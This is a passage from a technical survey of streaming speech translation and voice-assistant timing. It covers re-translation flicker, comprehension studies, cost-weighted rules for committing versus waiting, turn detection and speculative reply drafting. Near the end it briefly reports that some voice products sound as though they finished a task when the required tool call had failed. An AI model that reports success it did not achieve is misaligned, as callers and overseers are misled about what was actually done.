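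Agreement between candidates gives a stronger guarantee that words won't change than agreement between drafts. *Navigating the Minefield of MT Beam Search in Cascaded Streaming Speech Translation* (Rabatin, Seide and Chang, 2024) describes a Meta system for wearable devices that commits the opening words shared by every candidate in its beam. The final translation must extend one of those candidates, so the shared words cannot change. On English-to-Spanish sentences of more than ten words, each update changed 2.5% of the characters on the display with a beam of two, compared with 24% for plain re-translation.

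These rules draft text and discard some of it. The stable-prefix training that Hoang and colleagues published in September 2026 instead teaches a model to produce only the stable part, as in the "tease" example. The training target never gets shorter as the source prefix grows. For the German sentence, the target after four words would be "New drugs may", and the brief switch to "could" at step 5 would not shorten it. In use, the model has to continue from the words it has already committed, so the text never flickers.

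They compared this with withholding the last few words, using COMET scores averaged over a range of lags. From English to German, the untrained model scored 75.1 with words withheld. The best trained model reached 81.9 when it wrote only when its confidence passed a threshold. Withholding words is an old method but a strong baseline, scoring far above wait-k on the same untrained model.

Their paper also includes a version of the calibration test that the last section called for. On 64 sentences, they checked how well each model's confidence in continuing to write matched whether the next word belonged to the stable part. Stable-prefix training cut the average mismatch by 31 to 46%, and by about half when the model had seen less than a third of the sentence. Training only on full sentences made almost no difference. The test is limited because its standard is the model's own full-sentence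 translation, so a mistake that the model makes both early and late counts as stable.

*Confucius4-R2T2* (2026) applies the same idea to live transcription, again using the model's own output on the complete recording as the standard. Its developers arrived at the idea independently.

### What readers make of flicker

Content delay and similar metrics give no credit for a word until it stops changing. Whether this is fair depends on how readers use unfinished text, and few researchers have asked them.

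Flicker is unpleasant for viewers. In *Modeling and Improving Text Stability in Live Captions*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe commercial captions they recorded in 2022, in which Apple's translator showed "OK thank you so", then "Ok so I'm", then "OK so it is 11" before the finished sentence. In the same paper, 123 online workers rated captioned video clips. They reported more eye fatigue and distraction when the picture flickered more, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.33. These correlations are moderate, so most of the variation in the ratings has other causes.

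They also tested captions that keep their line breaks and replace a word only if the meaning changes, so "disney land" does not become "Disneyland". Viewers rated these captions, with smooth scrolling added, better than raw captions on five of six statements. The exception was how easily they could follow the video, the statement closest to a question about understanding.

Viewers' preferences also seem to depend on whether they have already read the text. Bahirwani and Xu (2023) report in *Modeling and improving text stability in live captions* that users in preliminary studies preferred stability to accuracy in captions already on the screen. Rabatin and colleagues found that users valued responsiveness over stability, and that some described the rewriting as "intelligent" behavior. These findings are compatible if people want new text quickly but don't want text they have already read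 to change.

Comprehension is the better test, and Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022), in *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation*, measured it. Fourteen Czech speakers watched or listened to nearly two hours of German material with live Czech subtitles, then answered questions about it. They found 33% of the answers with flickering subtitles and 36% in an artificial condition where the final wording appeared as early as the first drafts had. The difference was not significant. One person with unlimited time to read the finished translation found 59%. Having only one chance to read the text therefore reduced comprehension far more than the flicker did.

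In another comparison, viewers saw either early, flickering subtitles or stable ones with a long delay. The results depended on how much German they knew:

| | Early, with flicker | Late, without flicker |
|---|---|---|
| Some German | 59% | 40% |
| Little or no German | 30% | 34% |

The top row is based on three and four viewings, so it is weak evidence on its own. But a larger follow-up found significantly better comprehension with fast subtitles among people with advanced but limited knowledge of the source language. Javorský and colleagues had expected something like this. A viewer who follows most of the speech looks at the screen for a missing word and needs it immediately, while one who understands none of it reads every line and gains little from seeing it early.

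How the text changes matters too. In *Presenting Simultaneous Translation in Limited Space* (2020), a single Czech reader rated subtitles minute by minute. Small changes did not distract him from new text, but he complained about unstable translations and about resets, when the display jumps back because the system has rewritten a line that had already scrolled away.

So the assumption behind content delay is too harsh, at least for people who understand some of the source. It is also too lenient, because it treats a misleading draft as no worse than an empty screen. "New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer" is worse than nothing for a reader who looks away at that moment. If the restaurant's screen shows "Friday" for 1.2 seconds, the person taking the booking may write it down. Questions after a video can't detect this harm, because nobody in these studies had to act on a word while it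 could still change.

### Revision in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems avoid revision, but re-translation is still in use where the output is text. *ReSCUE* (2026) translates continuous sign language by redrafting as the video arrives, and steadies the text with biased search and withheld words, the two methods from 2019. With large language models, redrafting again takes a lot of computation, so *Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Re-Translation* (2025) uses the previous draft as a guess at the new one. The model can check the whole guess in one pass, which is faster than writing it word by word, and then only has to write the part after the first mismatch. Biasing the model towards the previous draft preserves more of the guess, which saves time and reduces flicker.

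Other systems revise their output only when something goes wrong. The competition entry described in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) sometimes wrote a full stop too early and then failed to continue. Its developers now let it rewrite its last two tokens when this happens, and the problem has not recurred.

The most informative recent experiment concerns what a revising system should learn to aim for. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Delivery Optimization for Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with Revisions*, started with a model that redrafts its translation every two seconds. They trained one copy with a reward for correct words visible in each draft, and another with a reward only for correct words that survived every later revision. Both rewards also included the quality of the final text. These are averages for English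 into five languages:

| | BLEU | Normalized erasure | Lag until words are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30.8 | 1.11 | 3.4 s |
| Reward for visible words | 31.3 | 4.51 | 3.4 s |
| Reward for surviving words | 31.6 | 0.94 | 3.1 s |

When the model was rewarded for visible words, it erased four times as much text, and its output did not become final any sooner. It is therefore sensible to give no reward in training for text that may still change, even though some readers get something from it.

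An erasure of 0.94 is still nearly five times the limit that Arivazhagan and colleagues set in 2020. The best version of this model showed its first words after 2.0 seconds of speech, compared with 2.7 for SeamlessStreaming, Meta's 2023 system that never revises. The model's words became final later, at an average lag of 3.1 seconds against 2.3, and it scored five BLEU points higher. It was trained on recordings from the same collection as the test, which gave it an advantage, but it still led by four to six points on two other collections.

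## What carries over from translation to conversation and action

A voice assistant seems to face the same choice as a translator, between waiting for more input and committing to output. The best translation policy, with its lag adjusted, may therefore seem suitable for deciding when an assistant should reply or call a tool.

That argument needs five premises, all of them true or nearly true in the translation experiments:

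1. The speaker does not react to the output.
2. A correct output for the full input exists, and early output can be compared with it.
3. The system knows where the input ends.
4. An error costs about the same wherever it falls.
5. Most of the output follows the order of the input.

The restaurant request, "Book a table for Friday at seven... no, Saturday", is a test of each:

| Premise | Translating the request | Replying to the caller | Booking the table |
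|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No reaction | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 2. Correct output exists | Holds | Mostly fails | Holds if the caller has given every detail |
| 3. Known end | Holds when someone has cut the audio into sentences | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Equal errors | Scores assume it | Fails | Fails badly |
| 5. Same order | Mostly holds | Fails | Fails, except for the choice of tool |

In conversation, an assistant's early output can change the rest of the input. A conference speaker carries on whatever the interpreter says, and in most tests the speaker is a recording. But if an assistant says "Friday at seven" while a caller is still thinking, she may correct the day sooner than she would have, or lose her thread and let the error stand. A recording of one call therefore can't show how the call would have gone under another policy. *SayWhen* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) hints at this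 effect. It ran a simulated customer through the same 30 shop tasks under four rules for when the assistant may speak, and the customer took between 363 and 412 turns in total, depending on the rule. Each task was run only once per rule, so some of that spread is chance.

The booking has one correct output, Saturday at seven, so Lin and colleagues could mark their six voice systems right or wrong. The reply has no single correct output. "Saturday at seven, for how many?" is a good answer, and so is "We're full on Saturday, would Friday do after all?", which depends on the restaurant's diary and not on anything the caller said. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Voice Agents* that a system can correctly understand an operation that the speaker has no authority to request. In that case, even the complete request doesn't determine what the system should do.

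The request "Book a table for Friday at seven" contains no sign that more is coming. Xu and colleagues separate the estimated end of the speech from the time when the system acts on its interpretation in a way that has lasting effects. Translation tests tend to merge the two. An assistant may have good reason to wait even after the speech has ended, for example while it works out who was speaking.

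BLEU gives "Friday" no more weight than any other word in a nine-word sentence. In a tool call, Xu and colleagues point out, a single wrong name or number can change the operation even when every other word is right. Errors aren't equally serious in translation either, as the example of Bonn and Ulm showed, but for tool calls the consequences differ so much that Hooper, Kang and colleagues sort tools by hand in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026). Tools that only read information may run before the request is complete, while tools that change something have to wait.

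Wait-3 is workable from German to English because about 85% of the words in human translations would need no guessing. Replies and actions may not follow the order of the input as closely. The reply "Saturday at seven is booked" starts with the last word of the request. The booking call needs that word and one from the middle, and the system can't send half a booking. It can identify only the kind of task early, because "Book a table" comes first and determines which tool to load.

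The general habits of translation research carry over: drafting privately, waiting where more input would help, and checking whether confident output stays correct. The specific lags and thresholds don't, because researchers tuned them on scores that count all errors equally. An assistant needs a rule that accounts for how serious each error is.

### A rule with the costs written in

Suppose the assistant has an output ready, such as "Friday at seven", and p is the probability that it is right. A wrong output costs R, and one more step of listening costs c. The expected cost of committing now is (1 − p) · R. If the assistant waits one step, it will commit to whatever output then looks best, which will be right with an average probability of p′. The expected cost of waiting is therefore c + (1 − p′) · R. Committing now is at least as good when

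(1 − p) · R ≤ c + (1 − p′) · R

which simplifies to

(p′ − p) · R ≤ c

Let one step be 0.6 seconds, about the time it takes to say "no, Saturday". The figures below are illustrative, with p = 0.90, p′ = 0.97 and c = 1:

| Output | R | Cost of committing now | Cost of waiting | Gain from waiting, (p′ − p) · R | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a screen | 2 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.14 | Commit |
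| Speech | 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Commit |
| A wrong booking | 100 | 10 | 4 | 7 | Wait |

R = 10 means that a spoken mistake bothers the caller as much as ten steps, or six seconds, of delay. Waiting becomes the better choice above R = 1 / 0.07, or about 14. A designer therefore needs only good reason to think that R for a wrong booking is well above 14, not an exact value. Speech is closer to the threshold, and a caller who minds spoken mistakes 50% more would be better served by a short wait.

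Waiting has value only because the output might change, and p′ − p is the chance that the next step turns a wrong output into a right one. In the example, there is a 7% chance that the caller says "no, Saturday" during the next step, which makes the assistant sure of Saturday. In the other 93% of cases it still says Friday, so it ends up right 7% + 90% = 97% of the time. This increase is not a rise in the model's confidence in Friday. If its probabilities are sound, more listening doesn't raise its probability for Friday on average, because the possible rises and falls cancel out.

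This differs from the usual confidence threshold. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a survey of methods for classifying a signal before all of it has arrived, examines whether each method weighs the harm from errors and delay, and whether it anticipates possible futures. The simplest methods, which are widely used, do neither and act once confidence passes a set level. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, for example, an assistant would require the same confidence for the screen and the booking. Many translation policies also use a fixed threshold. REINA comes closer to the rule here because it estimates how much more audio would help, but it applies the same penalty to every word.

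The rule also leaves out the option of asking the caller. If p and p′ are both 0.6, the gain from waiting is zero, and the rule favors making the booking on a 60% guess however large R is. That would be sensible only if the assistant had to guess, but it can ask "Friday or Saturday?", which a conference interpreter rarely can. If asking adds 3 to the total and raises p to 0.99, the total at R = 100 is 3 + 1 = 4, against 40 for guessing. The first premise fails here, which helps the assistant because the caller will answer.

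### When the next word is the wrong place to look

The rule compares committing now with committing one step later, so it ignores any information that arrives after that. For example, in the German sentence that was translated as "He was designed yesterday", the system has received "Er wurde" and gives its predicted verb a probability of, say, 0.2. The next word, "gestern" ("yesterday"), reveals almost nothing about the verb, so p′ is also 0.2, the gain is zero, and the system commits. The word after that is the verb, "renoviert" ("renovated"). With R = 10 and c = 1, waiting two steps gains (1 − 0.2) · 10 = 8 for a penalty of 2.

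The restaurant call has the same problem if each step is one word long. "No" doesn't name the new day, so the system can't correct the booking after hearing only that word. Two-word steps happen to solve the problem here, but a German verb can be much further away.

*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns when to stop testing candidates in a search, gives a simple example of how looking only one step ahead can end a search too early. Each observation costs 1/8. The first always shows 0, and the second shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. A searcher that looks one step ahead sees no possible gain and stops with nothing, but making both observations costs 1/4 and yields 1/2 on average.

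People have known about this for decades and still look one step ahead, because the exact calculation has to value every possible sequence of observations. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) describes designers of expert systems who assumed they would run only one more test, even when they could run many.

### Wald's sequential test

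The general problem is older than machine translation. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) describes a person who at each stage can either stop and act or gather more information, and who incurs a loss both for gathering information and for acting wrongly. The theory of *optimal stopping* studies when such a person should stop.

The best-known result in sequential analysis is the test for choosing between two hypotheses that Wald (1945) developed in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. If the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one, the tester stops and accepts the hypothesis under which the data are more probable. Otherwise the tester takes another observation.

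Suppose a caller on a bad line says either "Sunday" or "Monday", the two are equally likely, and the assistant hears each repetition correctly 80% of the time. Every "Sunday" it hears multiplies the ratio by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and every "Monday" divides it by 4. After one "Sunday", the probability of Sunday is 0.8. With R = 100 and a cost of 1 for each further repetition, these are the expected costs from that point on, if the assistant keeps asking until one day leads the other by a set number:

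| Stop when one day leads by | Probability of being right | Expected further repetitions | Expected cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

A lead of three gives the lowest loss, although real callers would lose patience, which would increase the loss from each repetition. The one-step rule stops at a lead of one, the worst row in the table, because another repetition can only confirm "Sunday" or produce a tie. Neither gives the assistant a reason to switch to Monday, so p′ = p = 0.8 whatever the value of R.

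*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) explains why it is hard to choose observations when it takes several to change a decision. If each extra observation were worth less than the one before, choosing them one at a time would be guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible result. The guarantee doesn't hold in these cases because the first observation may be worth nothing and a later one a great deal.

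Wald's test avoids the trap because its limits account for everything that might follow. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* derives the test from the same terms as the commitment rule, a loss for each kind of error and a penalty c for each observation. It also shows that the limits stay fixed because the observations are independent and drawn from the same distribution, so what may follow depends only on the current probability.

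Information in speech arrives unevenly. In "Er wurde gestern renoviert", nearly all the information about the verb is in the last word. A good policy would require near certainty before that word and much less after it. A single confidence threshold for the whole sentence therefore copies Wald's test without meeting the condition that justifies it, which is that observations are independent and identically distributed.

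### Looking further ahead

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter from the same UCLA course on optimal stopping, shows that the one-step rule can be wrong only when it favors stopping. If looking one step ahead favors waiting, then waiting is right, because at least one plan that waits beats stopping now. If it favors stopping, looking further ahead might reverse the choice. In the worked numbers, the decision to wait on the booking is therefore safe, provided that the probabilities are right, while the decisions to commit on the screen and in speech are provisional.

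The chapter therefore suggests a practical shortcut, which is to use the one-step rule until it favors stopping and only then compute two steps ahead, then three.

Chow and Robbins (1961) called a problem *monotone* if, once the one-step rule favors stopping, it will keep favoring it whatever arrives later. In a monotone problem with a known last step, no rule that looks further ahead does better than the one-step rule. The chapter's example is a proofreader who pays for each reading and for each misprint left in. If every reading is likely to find fewer misprints than the last, the proofreader should stop as soon as the misprints another reading is expected to catch would cost no more than the reading itself. The German sentence is not monotone, because the rule favors committing after "wurde" but waiting after "gestern".

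Another method compares stopping now with stopping at each fixed time in the future. Suppose the reward for stopping is 1 now, 0 at the next step and 2 at the one after. The one-step rule stops now, while the fixed-time rule waits for the 2. A translator could use this method to compare committing now with committing at the end of the clause. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) applies the same idea to incoming signals. Its method estimates the cost of error plus delay at every future step and commits only if no later step has a lower estimated cost. Otherwise it waits one step and recalculates. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) notes that this approach goes wrong when the cost forecast is inaccurate, and extends it to decisions that a system can later take back, such as text shown on a screen.

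Even the fixed-time rule can stop too soon. The UCLA chapter gives an estimation problem in which looking one step ahead, looking two steps ahead, and looking to any single future time all favor stopping immediately. But taking one observation and then either stopping or continuing to the 41st does better.

The complete solution works backwards from the last step and computes a value for every possible history. According to the chapter, this is too large for a computer even with only ten possible values per observation and 20 steps, and a spoken word has thousands of possible values. The method also needs a last step known in advance, which a phone call lacks. But a problem with an unknown end can still be solvable. In an exercise in *Applications. Markov Models*, the deadline arrives at random at a known, constant rate, and the best policy is still a fixed threshold.

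Newer systems learn the comparison from data. *STARE* (2026), a method for agents that answer questions about long videos, learns from recorded runs whether stopping at a given checkpoint beats letting the agent continue, with a penalty for computation. The agent's actions don't change the video, so recorded runs are fair evidence. Recorded phone calls would be weaker evidence because they show only how callers responded to the policy in use at the time.

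The effect of R holds under all these refinements. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which studies early warnings that a dialogue is failing, proves that when penalties for delay are additive, putting more weight on accuracy never makes the best policy stop sooner.

### Probabilities the rule can use

Every version of the rule needs p to be calibrated, and *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) shows how easily a developer can get this wrong. Khan's program reads an instruction word by word and estimates which of three to seven objects on a table the speaker wants a robot to pick up. It commits irreversibly when one object's probability reaches 0.9. Before committing, it rescales its probabilities by a single number, the *temperature*, which spreads them out or sharpens them.

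Khan fitted the temperature twice, once on synonyms and recognition errors that the model had seen in training, and once on new ones. Then he tested both versions on a third set of unfamiliar wording:

| Temperature fitted on | Correct commits | Wrong commits | Right when it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 65.0% | 15.2% | 81% |
| New wording | 59.0% | 5.0% | 92% |

The first version looked better on ordinary instructions, so a developer who tested only on those would have chosen it. On unfamiliar wording, when its top probability was above 0.9, that probability averaged 0.997, but it chose the right object only 82% of the time. At R = 100, the average penalty from errors would be 0.3 according to the model's probabilities, but the true figure would be 18. These tests used typed instructions with simulated recognition errors and no physical robot, so real speech could be harder.

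Raising the probability threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 changed no decisions, because a single decisive word pushed the probability past all of those levels at once. On unfamiliar wording, about 4 to 5% of instructions still ended in a wrong commitment. If a wrong action would do enough harm to require a lower error rate, the system needs a different check, such as asking a question.

The rule also needs p′, which is harder to estimate because it depends on what people might say next. For the restaurant, a developer could count how often callers correct a day within 0.6 seconds of giving the time, at least in recordings where the other side stays silent.

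Huang and colleagues largely avoid both estimates by choosing a safer thing to say. For the unfinished request "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether...", a language model writes four possible endings, with a plan for each. The caller might want to track, return, exchange or cancel the order, but all four plans begin by looking it up, so the assistant can say "I'll pull up the order". In the rule, p for that sentence is close to 1, so waiting gains almost nothing. The system never carries out or announces a change to the order before the caller has finished.

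One test used 72 constructed half-requests, each with four possible endings. Speaking only when all four plans agreed gave a useful early sentence in 6.0% of cases and no contradictions. Following the most probable plan gave 8.2%, but the real ending contradicted some of the sentences. The low figures are partly due to planning delay. The model took a median of 1.6 seconds to write its plans, and without that delay the 6.0% would have been 22.2%. A handwritten pattern for common shop requests, which needs no planning, reached 31.7%.

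At the restaurant, the equivalent is "Let me look at the tables", which works for both Friday and Saturday. It would be wrong only if the caller's "no" turned out to mean they didn't want a table at all.

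## Answering before the user has finished

After a caller says "Book a table for Friday at seven", the next half second of silence is much the same whether she has finished or is about to say "no, Saturday". An assistant can therefore interrupt her by answering during a pause, or leave an unnecessary silence by waiting after she has finished.

### Timing the silence

The simplest detector is a silence timer like the one in early cascades. The pause lengths in *Speculative End-Turn Detector for Efficient Speech Chatbot Assistant* (Ok, Yoo and Lee, 2025) give an idea of how badly this works. To train a better detector, they had a speech synthesizer read written dialogues aloud and stretched some of the hesitations into pauses. They drew the lengths from a distribution chosen to resemble ordinary conversation, with a mean of 0.7 seconds. For that distribution, a timer would make this many mistakes:

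| Timer | Mid-turn pauses it takes for the end of the turn |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 87% |
| 0.5 s | 64% |
| 1.0 s | 20% |
| 1.5 s | 5% |
| 2.0 s | 1% |

The caller also waits out the full timer after every finished request before the assistant starts working on an answer. A timer long enough to avoid interrupting 95% of pauses therefore adds 1.5 seconds of silence to every turn. People talking to each other leave about 0.2 seconds between turns, according to a 2009 study cited by Agora, a company that sells real-time audio technology.

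Silence is also weak evidence that a speaker has finished. Ok and colleagues collected 166 hours of real conversation, mostly from YouTube, and labeled every silence longer than 0.2 seconds. Silences after which the same speaker continued totaled 7.8 hours, while those after which the other person took over totaled only 3.5. The true balance is less lopsided because many quick handovers fall below the 0.2-second limit, but people who have finished clearly don't account for most of the long silence.

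### Listening to the words and the voice

A better detector also uses what the caller has said. "Book a table for" is obviously unfinished, so an assistant can wait through a long pause after it. Xu and colleagues list several systems that judge completeness from meaning, including Phoenix-VAD. Words alone don't help after "at seven", because the request is already complete, but pitch and rhythm may still show that the caller has more to say.

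Models that reliably tell pauses from finished turns are too large to run comfortably ten times a second. In tests by Ok and colleagues, a network with about one million parameters was right 79.7% of the time, while one with 94 million was right 99.3% of the time. Their system uses both. The small network runs on the user's device and does the easier task of checking whether each 100 milliseconds of sound contains speech. After two silent chunks in a row, the large network, on a server, determines whether the silence is a pause or the end of the turn. The large network runs only once per silence, which cuts the computation more than tenfold with a small loss of accuracy.

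That saves computing but doesn't shorten the caller's wait, which still includes the 0.2 seconds of silence and the time the server takes to answer. Despite its name, the system doesn't prepare any reply early.

The 99.3% is probably due in large part to the synthetic recordings. In the real recordings, the label depends on who spoke next. If the listener started talking too soon, the label marks the end of a turn even though the speaker had more to say. Three people who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 85.4% of them.

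A detector can correctly identify that the caller has finished speaking but wrongly treat what she said as a request to the assistant. For example, she might have turned to her partner and asked, "Friday at seven?" Xu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which a turn detector doesn't solve.

### Deciding all the time

A full-duplex model produces either speech or silence at each short step, much as Hikari produced either a translation or WAIT, so it needs no separate detector. Moshi, which works this way, has a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds.

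Agora compared ChatGPT's full-duplex GPT-Live with the older, turn-based Advanced voice mode. The median delay was nearly the same, but one in ten of the older system's replies took at least 2.3 seconds, nearly double its median, while GPT-Live's 90th-percentile delay was only about 0.1 seconds above its median. The standard deviation fell from 489 to 104 milliseconds. When a reply is late, a caller who can't tell whether the assistant has heard her may start her request again, and the assistant then has to handle that as new input.

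### How often current systems get it wrong

For speech-to-speech models, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes four tests adapted from earlier versions of Full-Duplex-Bench. One checks that the model stays silent while the user pauses, which catches cutting in. Another checks that it takes its turn when the user has finished, which catches dead air. The remaining two cover interruptions and small noises of agreement such as "mm-hmm". The firm combines the four into one score, which appears here beside its measure of delay, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

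| | Conversation score | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, September 2025 preview | 30.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, December 2025 preview | 44.0% | – |
| GPT Realtime, August 2025 | 93.9% | 0.98 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | 97.3% | 1.24 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 97.0% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 94.5% | 0.39 s |
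| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 98.9% | 8.83 s |

Google's models improved greatly in about a year, while OpenAI's were already good in 2025. A model that scores in the nineties can still have a serious fault. If the four tests count equally, a model with 94.5% could cut in on 22% of pauses and do everything else perfectly, or it could never cut in and make all its errors on the other tests.

The last row shows that a system can do well on one of the two errors and badly on the other. StepAudio 3 has the best conversation score on the leaderboard but takes nearly nine seconds to start an answer. The delays come from a separate test of spoken reasoning questions, so it may well reply faster to a request to book a table. But a caller left waiting nine seconds would probably hang up, and the conversation score doesn't reflect that.

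### Drafting a reply during the pause

An assistant can hide some of its own delay by working on the reply before it is sure that the user has stopped. Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation*, the documentation for a commercial voice agent, describes two moments in every turn, with a *speculative window* between them:

1. The speech recognizer becomes moderately confident that the user has stopped. The agent closes the utterance internally and sends the text to the language model.
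2. The model writes a reply and the synthesizer turns it into audio, which the agent holds back.
3. If the user speaks again, the agent throws away the reply and goes back to listening.
4. If the recognizer becomes fully confident instead, the agent confirms the turn and releases the audio.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the restaurant caller pauses for 0.6 seconds after "seven", and that the recognizer needs 0.2 seconds of silence to be moderately confident that the caller has finished and 0.7 to be sure. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* allows 375 milliseconds for the language model and 100 for the synthesizer, out of a total delay of about 1.1 seconds.

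| Time | Caller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | Finishes "at seven" | Listens |
| 2.3 s | Silent | Starts drafting a reply about Friday |
| 2.7 s | Begins "no" | Discards the draft |
| 3.3 s | Finishes "Saturday" | Listens |
| 3.5 s | Silent | Starts drafting a reply about Saturday |
| 4.0 s | Silent | Confirms the turn and plays the reply |

The caller hears an answer 0.7 seconds after she finishes. An agent that waited until 4.0 seconds to begin drafting would have taken nearly 1.2 seconds. Drafting early wastes one request to the language model, but the caller never hears the draft about Friday.

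If she had paused for a full second, the agent would have confirmed the turn at 2.8 seconds and talked about Friday. Speculation removes the model's processing time from the delay, but judging whether she has finished is as hard as before.

A developer can let the agent start drafting at a lower level of confidence, which makes replies faster but discarded drafts more common. This is usually worthwhile because a wrong draft wastes only a little computing. Under the commitment rule, the agent can therefore start a draft on evidence that would be far too weak to justify speaking.

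Deepgram makes an exception for function calls, which by default run as soon as the language model issues them, before the end of the user's turn is confirmed. The company reasons that most functions only read data and that calling them early saves the most time. In its own example of the danger, a user says "that's all I need", the agent calls the function that ends the call, and the user adds "actually, put me through to a person". The agent can mark the function as canceled, but it has already hung up. Developers can set an option that makes such functions wait for confirmation. Waiting still seems the better default, because a developer who forgets the option on a booking function gets bookings from half-finished requests.

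Even the option doesn't cover long pauses, because the agent keeps the old silence timer as a fallback, and it confirms the turn after a fixed period however unsure the recognizer is. Confirmation releases the functions that were waiting, so a caller who stops after "seven" to look at her diary may find that the assistant has booked Friday.

### Saving part of the draft

Deepgram's agent discards its whole reply when the user keeps talking, whereas *PredGen* (Li and Grover, 2025) revises its reply. It drafts an answer to the first few words of a request and prepares audio for the answer's first sentence. Each time more words arrive, it checks the draft against the longer request and rewrites only the parts that no longer fit.

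A system might draft a reply that begins "I can book Friday at seven" before the user adds "no, Saturday". The language model then reads the full request and the draft together in one pass, which is much faster than writing the draft again. For each word in the draft, it computes which word it would now choose. It keeps "I can book", rejects "Friday" and writes the rest from that point. If the whole first sentence passes the final check, the system plays the audio immediately. If none of it passes, the check has added a short delay.

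This strict test rejects harmless differences. For example, a model asked to name its favorite country in Asia might draft one country and then slightly prefer another, though either would do. A looser version accepts any word among the model's top few choices. A third version asks the model to judge, yes or no, whether the first sentence is consistent with the request. It can accept the sentence as a whole, but the system can't reuse the computation from this check when it continues the response.

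With a seven-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, PredGen roughly halved the time from the end of the request to the first sound. The test conditions were favorable. Li and Grover left out speech recognition and fed the system typed text at 0.5 seconds a word, slower than the 0.3 seconds assumed so far. The system also received the exact end point of each prompt. The prompts came from chat logs and standard question sets, where people rarely change their minds halfway. On the restaurant call, the gain would depend on whether the draft mentioned the day.

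### Thinking while listening

A model that reasons before it answers has a longer delay to hide than the time it takes to write one sentence. SHANKS (Chiang et al., 2025) splits incoming speech into fixed-length chunks. After each chunk, the model writes unspoken reasoning while the next one arrives. By the time the user stops speaking, much of the reasoning is done.

Such notes should stay useful more often than a drafted reply when the user changes their mind. If the model has worked out that the caller wants a table and that it still needs the number of guests, and the caller then says "no, Saturday", only the day changes. But SHANKS can also call tools between chunks, and Hooper and colleagues object that methods like it cannot correct a call that turns out to be wrong once the rest of the request arrives.

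Their own system, from 2026, marks each piece of the request as partial or final. After a partial piece, the model can reason, call a tool or pause. If it tries to answer before the final piece, the software rejects the answer and makes the model generate again. With this method, the existing cloud models they tested finished 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, with a minor loss of accuracy. Two three-billion-parameter models that they trained for the purpose finished 1.6 to 2.2 times faster. At 2.2 times the speed, a two-second response would take 0.9 seconds, just under the one second that Hooper and colleagues give as the limit for conversation to feel natural.

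All of these gains still depend on the end-of-turn detector, which has to identify the final piece of input. If it fires while the user is only pausing, the model can answer an incomplete request, even if it has reasoned carefully.

### Opening phrases

The assistant can also keep thinking after the user has stopped, if it speaks at the same time. Saying "Let me look at the tables" gives it about 1.8 seconds to work, at 0.3 seconds a word. STITCH, another method that Hooper and colleagues describe, alternates unspoken reasoning with speech during the reply.

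Opening phrases differ from the rest of an answer because the assistant chooses them before it knows what the answer is. How much they commit it to varies a great deal. Here are five that the restaurant assistant could use after "at seven", and whether each still fits what happens next:

| Opener | Caller adds "no, Saturday" | Caller adds "no, forget it" | The restaurant is full |
|---|---|---|---|
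| "Okay" | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| "Let me look at the tables" | Fits | Wrong | Fits |
| "Let me look at Friday" | Wrong | Wrong | Fits |
| "Sure, I'll book it" | Fits | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Friday at seven is booked" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

"Let me look at the tables" and "Sure, I'll book it" both still fit if the caller changes the day, so a test built only on self-corrections would rate them equally. But if no table is free, the assistant can't keep the promise in the second reply. "Sure" is also wrong when a caller asks to change the card on somebody else's account, and the assistant can't know that until it has checked who is calling. Even "Okay" carries some risk, since the caller may take it for a yes.

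Naming the day still has one advantage, since the caller may hear it and correct it sooner.

When a voice assistant starts replying before the user has finished, its opening words influence the rest of the reply. After saying "Sure, I'll book it", the model has to go ahead with the booking or contradict itself aloud. Similarly, a translation model that has received too little input tends to continue its own sentence.

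Some voice products sound as though they have done what the user asked when the necessary tool call has failed. This happened in some conversations in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), in which paid participants carried out the same task, such as ordering a takeaway, with two unidentified voice systems and chose the one they preferred. The system people liked best in August, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting, made the correct final tool call in 74.6% of conversations, compared with 94.7% for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0.

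### What 0.39 seconds measures

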